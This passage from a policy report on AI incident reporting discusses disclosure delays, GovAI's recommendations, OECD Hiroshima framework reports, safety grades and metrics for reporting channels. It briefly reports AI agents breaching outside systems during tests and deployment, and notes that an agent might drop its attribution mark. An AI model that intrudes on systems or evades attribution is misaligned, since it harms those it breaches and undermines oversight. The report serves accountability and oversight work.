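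When a developer has no duty to report an incident, whom it tells and how soon depend on its own practices. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

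OpenAI's apology suggests that a developer should warn affected organisations before it can fully explain an incident. An affected organisation can often search its logs and change its passwords once it knows the times, the network addresses and the systems that the agent reached. Without a warning, it may also delete evidence. The developer can send these details to a named security contact on the first day, say that the cause is still unknown, and follow with a full account weeks later. Anthropic says it has notified all the parties affected by the four intrusions and each agency involved in the October cases, and it briefed the White House on the latter.

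### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara's brief for GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the industry learns from them. The public has learned of the recent cases only through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. The brief recommends that policymakers:

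1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough;
4. require more reliable attribution of agents, so that others can tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports;
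7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The second recommendation would probably make the most difference, because all four incidents in the table of dates happened during tests, and the EU's duty may not cover unreleased models. It would also be easy to write into law, since it changes only where a duty applies.

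Attribution may be the most underrated of the seven. If an agent's messages had carried a mark identifying its developer, the Philadelphia police could have written to Anthropic in July, and it would have mattered much less that nobody at the company noticed for ten weeks. Such a mark might also have settled the dispute between researchers and OpenAI about what the agents were doing in the RubyGems case. An agent that breaks its limits might drop the mark, so attribution would work best if the developer's network added it automatically.

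Neither the EU's rules nor the American ones require independent investigation. Notifying the AI Office did not oblige OpenAI to let anyone else examine the breach, and the outside inquiry it allowed covered a single week. Kara writes that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. A law requiring investigations would still have to define which cases are serious enough, and someone would have to decide whether a case qualifies before knowing all the facts.

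### Do candid reports feed lawsuits?

Developers have reason to resist these proposals because, as Hoefer warns, a candid report can also serve as evidence against the company. Its lawyers may therefore make the report as short and late as the law allows.

The fear of criminal liability may be exaggerated at present. The main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta note that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself, and conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such breaches. Companies can still face civil claims, and Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents already includes a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face.

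IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from a policy institute, recommends rules that protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. A narrow version of this protection would keep the report itself out of court, but victims like the neighbour whose prescription leaked could still sue on other evidence, such as logs and witnesses, as they can now. A broad version that excused the underlying harm would let a developer avoid a claim by reporting quickly, and would give it less reason to prevent the next leak. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible, since nobody yet knows whether protected reports from AI companies would be more candid.

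IAPS also proposes a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence companies of this size, and somebody would have to judge whether they had acted in good faith.

Staying silent also has consequences, which companies may underestimate. OpenAI had to apologise to Australia, and the AI Office sent formal requests after finding the companies' voluntary documents inadequate. But only companies that are caught face such consequences, so protection for early reports would work better alongside a penalty for concealing incidents than in place of one.

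### Would wide duties flood the recipient?

If developers must report every near miss, officials may receive more reports than they can read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 such runs would have 1,900 events to report. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, and the second stage found only the four intrusions that the company already knew about.

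These figures are a good argument against requiring a separate notice for each event, but a weak one against collecting near misses. A developer could report the serious cases at once and send a quarterly table of the rest, listing the kind of behaviour, the safeguard that stopped it and how many times it happened. Officials would lose little, because near misses are mostly useful in aggregate. Hoefer makes the related point that a body of reports can show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming events rarely lead to harm.

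*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A law can require reports above a high threshold, with deadlines and penalties, while a separate voluntary channel takes anything else that a developer, employee or victim wants to send. It may help if the body running the voluntary channel has no power to punish, since people are more willing to describe a mistake to someone who can't fine them.

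A threshold for mandatory reporting can also be too high to be useful. If no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition, the state may receive almost no reports of the kind of failure that worries officials most, and so learn little about it.

### Open models and agents

The American laws cover a small group of companies. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the RAISE Act also bases its thresholds on the computing power and money used for training. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that such thresholds leave out two growing sources of incidents: models that anyone can download and agents built on models of any size.

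Their most worrying example dates from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers would not see such a worm, because the models don't run on their servers. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were available by early 2026, and half of those downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly reached more than four million users after its release in September.

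Matias and Zhang propose basing the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate, and spreading reporting duties across the whole supply chain. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file.

Computing power is a poor measure of what an agent can do to other people's systems. The Philadelphia tip, for example, came from one of Anthropic's smaller models. But a computing threshold lets a company know before release whether the law applies to it. "Autonomy" is much harder to measure, and a rule based on it could cover every shop with a booking agent, which would make the number of reports a real problem. A workable rule might start with deployers whose agents have many users or can reach sensitive systems such as medical records, and require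 only a short report.

If the pharmacy chain ran its assistant on a downloaded model, that rule would make the chain responsible for reporting the leaked prescriptions, which the model's developer could not see. The rule would not help when someone releases a worm on purpose, since that person will not file a report. For deliberate attacks with open models, officials will have to rely on the victims and on the companies whose networks carry the attack.

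## Checking whether developers do what the codes ask

Reporting laws cover only severe incidents at a few developers. For most measures in the codes, such as a usable reporting form or a record of each incident, the G7's only check is a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own practices. Outsiders have started grading companies, but hardly anyone has measured how well reporting channels work.

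### The OECD's questionnaire

In March 2024 the G7 promised to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima code and asked the OECD to work out a way to do it. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The OECD launched the finished Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025.

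The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the questions on flaws and incidents come down to these:

- Does the organisation use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks?
- Can many kinds of people reach its reporting channels, and does it reward disclosure?
- Can third parties report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities to it?
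- How does it manage vulnerabilities?
- Does it document what it does about reported incidents?
- How does it share information about incidents with others, and does it report them publicly?

These follow Actions 2 and 4 of the code closely. But the OECD put several questions in one box, which made some easy to skip. For example, the box on reporting channels and rewards also included a question about risk metrics.

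The OECD publishes every answer in full under the organisation's name and "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" it first. Participating organisations can receive recognition under a brand named after the Hiroshima process, but the OECD states that it is not endorsing their practices or certifying that they comply with the code. The first version did require organisations to confirm that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge. Readers therefore get a dated statement that they can later compare with what the company did. This is an improvement on 2023, when a company could just announce that it followed the code.

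### Twenty submissions or 25 reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses submissions from 20 organisations, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* web page describes the same analysis as covering 25 reports.

The dates on the OECD's list of reports account for the difference. Twenty reports had appeared by 28 May 2025, and no more appeared until October. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys then brought the total to 25 by the end of the year. The analysis came out on 25 September, so it can't have covered those five. The web page seems to combine the year's total with a paper that covered only part of the year.

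### What the first round showed

In its own summary, the OECD found that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate risks (OECD (2025)). But these findings rest on what the organisations wrote about themselves.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, were more critical. They read the 24 submissions available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. They found that most answers in the submissions were general and hard to verify. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

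The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

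They also noticed that some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and relied on documents they had already published. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework submitted a report.

### Four companies answer the same questions

The table below compares OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with the reports that Anthropic and two Japanese companies, NEC and ABEJA, submitted under the same title that year. The page counts come from an appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

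| Question | OpenAI (30 pages) | Anthropic (10 pages) | NEC (18 pages) | ABEJA (10 pages) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How can outsiders report problems, and are there rewards? | A disclosure policy, a form for unwanted model behaviour and a bug bounty | See the company's Transparency Hub | A process for escalating security incidents; no rewards | The public repository that holds its model; no rewards |
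| Does the company document its response to incidents? | Investigation logs, reviews of causes and corrective actions, and notes on lessons learned | See the Transparency Hub | Yes, under its rules for escalating security incidents | Yes, under internal rules |
| Does it tell the public about incidents? | When appropriate, for incidents with a broader impact | See the Transparency Hub; it also shares information through the Frontier Model Forum | No, it tells the customers concerned | It will post them in the repository |

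OpenAI's answer on records is the most specific of the four because it lists documents an auditor could ask to see, but it covers only "significant" incidents and doesn't define the word. Its answer on telling the public is much weaker. The phrase "when appropriate" fits both the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 and the weeks it reportedly kept quiet about the German wiki, so no event could show that the answer was wrong.

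Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub for almost everything. There, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes channels for outsiders and three main ways for employees to raise safety concerns, including an emergency alert system. But the company can edit the Hub at any time, as it did in early 2025 when it removed its White House commitments, so readers of the 2025 report can't be sure what the linked pages contained when Anthropic submitted it. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer in the report itself, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere.

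NEC's answers are short and sometimes unflattering, which makes them more useful than many longer ones. NEC says it pays no rewards and does not publish incidents. Not publishing is easier to understand for a company that mostly sells to other businesses. However, NEC describes a reporting process only for security incidents, so it is unclear where someone would report an error such as a wrong dose.

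ABEJA lets anyone report a problem in the open discussion area of its model's repository. This is simple and requires no secrecy agreement, but a vulnerability posted there becomes public before ABEJA can prepare a fix or warn people who have downloaded the model. A private address for security reports would solve this.

All four companies answered "yes" when the OECD asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks. None said in these answers how many reports it had received or how long it took to respond.

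### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The OECD wanted to attract smaller companies in particular and to extend the framework "beyond large model developers" to other developers and deployers (OECD). Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them. The pharmacy chain could therefore take part and would see which questions the OECD recommends for it.

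Many questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* combine boxes to tick with space for an explanation. Several would help a person who wants to report a flaw:

- Who can use the reporting channels, and are they always open to that group? The list of groups includes people whom AI affects indirectly, such as the neighbour in the pharmacy example.
- What is the web address, or how else can someone submit a report?
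- Does the organisation have a disclosure programme with a safe harbour?
- Does that programme follow the two international standards on handling vulnerabilities?
- How are incident records kept, and, optionally, when must staff tell senior leaders or outsiders?

The question asking for a web address may be the most valuable addition, because a reader can check the address in a minute. The safe harbour checkbox is less informative, because a company can tick it even if its promise excludes jailbreaks or lets the company close testers' accounts.

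The OECD still doesn't ask how many reports an organisation receives, how quickly it answers them or how many flaws it fixes, though companies could volunteer these figures in a field for "metrics used". One optional question does ask for the staff time and annual expense of compliance work.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by the time of its launch, according to the OECD. By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports, about 20 of them from organisations on the pledge list. Ten came from French organisations, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. France had no reports in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere also submitted reports. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to, but their reports had not yet been published. Neither Meta nor xAI took part in the first round.

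The OECD originally planned to base its next review on reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 (OECD). The review had not appeared by early December. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff blog post of 23 November, gives a new cut-off of 15 January 2027. The post draws on 31 reports submitted between June and September.

A second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, shows some of what the new format makes possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe looking beyond the model to the tools, data and connected systems that an agent can reach. Eight of 26 is low after a year in which agents broke into other organisations' servers. But reporting is voluntary, and an organisation may assess such risks without mentioning it.

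### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks experts to grade AI companies. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The grades follow the US system, in which an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. Ten of the indicators are about information sharing, the area closest to incident reporting.

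| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Points, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
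| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index also found the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. A score soon goes out of date if companies can withdraw their promises, so regular editions of the index are more useful than a single assessment.

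The three leading companies all got their best grade for information sharing, possibly because it is the easiest area in which to earn credit with documents. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed evidence for Google under an indicator on serious incidents, including a report on how criminals and state-backed groups misuse Gemini and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information. Both are useful, but neither shows whether Google responds to individual reports, such as one from a parent about a wrong dose.

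Wang and colleagues did a narrower study of the White House commitments. They broke the text into 30 items, which makes their scores easier to trace to a particular promise, but they too relied on what companies had published.

Piao and colleagues' study of disclosure policies is narrower still, and probably the most useful to a would-be reporter. Another version of that paper, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), sorts the companies by how they treat reports about AI. Only 17%, typically companies that provide models, state which reports they accept. 44% have policies that do not mention AI, and 39% reject reports about AI or have no disclosure channel.

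Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations, most of them Japanese, that took part in the first round of the Reporting Framework, and proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Companies objected to being scored, according to Bogen and colleagues, who also suggest that companies may resist closer comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices.

That motive is plausible, but there is also a good argument against ranking these reports. Scores based on companies' descriptions of themselves reward good writing. NEC might lose points for plainly stating that it doesn't publish incidents, while a company that promises to publish "when appropriate" might not. A small company such as ABEJA would also compete with companies that can assign a team to the questionnaire. These objections are much weaker against scores based on results, since a small company can answer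 messages as quickly as a large one.

The most direct way to get such results is to send companies test reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got one reply to the 20 reports it sent OpenAI, which no grader would have predicted from OpenAI's policies alone. Such tests require few resources, but the testers should use harmless examples and tell the company afterwards, so that staff don't spend weeks on an invented case.

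### Four measures of a working channel

Test reports show whether a company replies, but outsiders usually can't see what happens next. For that, developers would have to publish figures from their own records. Four measures would cover most of the work:

| Measure | A version that is hard to manipulate | What developers publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to acknowledge | The median and the slowest tenth, for each channel, without automatic replies | Anthropic and OpenAI publish a target of three business days for security reports, but not how often they meet it |
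| Time to fix | The share of all valid reports resolved within 30 and 90 days | Dates for individual cases, such as the 18 days Anthropic took to prepare a new filter for Fable 5 |
| Share from outside | The number of confirmed flaws that outsiders and staff each noticed first | Google has published how many reports one bounty programme received, but not the number its staff found |
| Recurrence | The share of fixed flaws that return when staff repeat the original test after an update | Nothing regular |

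No major developer seems to publish any of the four figures regularly. Google comes closest with its account of the first year of its rewards for generative AI, which gives the number of reports and the share that led to a change. The account doesn't show how long the changes took or whether they lasted.

A carelessly defined metric can hide a problem. Suppose a developer receives 100 valid reports, fixes 60 of them in ten days each and never fixes the other 40. Its average time to fix looks excellent at ten days because the average leaves out the unfixed reports. The share fixed within 90 days, here 60%, would give a much better picture. A developer could still raise that share by rejecting difficult reports as invalid, so it should also publish the number it rejects and let an auditor check a sample.

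The share found by outsiders is the hardest figure to interpret. If outsiders and staff each find 50 flaws in a year, the share is 50%. If better monitoring then helps staff find 150 while outsiders still find 50, the share falls to 25%, even though the reporting channel works as well as before. The table therefore includes both numbers. A developer should want few serious incidents to be noticed first by outsiders, because its own monitoring missed each of those.

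Recurrence is the measure most specific to AI. Retraining can bring back a flaw that staff thought they had removed, and a filter may not work as well with a new model. If staff keep a test for each of 200 fixed flaws and 12 reappear after an update, the recurrence rate is 6%.

Developers have fewer reasons to withhold these figures than incident records, because totals don't reveal a working jailbreak or anyone's prescription. Compiling them should also take only modest effort for a company such as OpenAI, which says it already keeps investigation logs. Staff may close cases too early to meet published targets, but a recurrence rate would reveal some of these early closures. The OECD could add the four measures to its next version. Bogen and colleagues recommend something similar, with more quantitative questions and a note of which answers an independent auditor has checked, when, and with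 what result.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of AI incidents in the news rose from roughly 50 a month in 2020 to nearly 500 a month in early 2026, according to figures that the bank MUFG (2026) takes from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Over that period, far more people began using AI and journalists paid more attention to its failures, so the increase doesn't show that AI systems became ten times as dangerous.

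The same problem affects a developer's own records, because the number of reports depends on both how often a system fails and what share of those failures people notice and report. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant leaks 1,000 prescriptions in its first year and customers report 2% of the leaks, or 20. The chain then makes the assistant safer and adds a button for reporting problems. The next year there are 400 leaks and customers report 25% of them, or 100. Reports have increased fivefold, although leaks have fallen by 60%.

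Figures on usage and severity can help to show whether a rise in reported incidents reflects better reporting or worse failures. If incidents rise by half while the number of conversations doubles, the rate per conversation has fallen by a quarter. People tend to notice the worst incidents even when reporting is poor, so a new reporting button should mostly add minor cases and near misses. If deaths and large leaks rise as fast as everything else, the system is probably doing more harm.

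The best check is for a developer's staff to examine a random sample of conversations every quarter, always using the same method, because this doesn't depend on complaints. If they find 40 failures in 10,000 conversations one quarter and 20 in a sample of the same size the next, the assistant has probably improved, regardless of whether the number of reports rose or fell. A sample of this size will miss very rare failures, so the developer still needs people to report those.

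Graders should therefore be careful about counting disclosed incidents against a company. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only because it went back through records of its own tests, and a developer that had not done so would have had fewer incidents to disclose.
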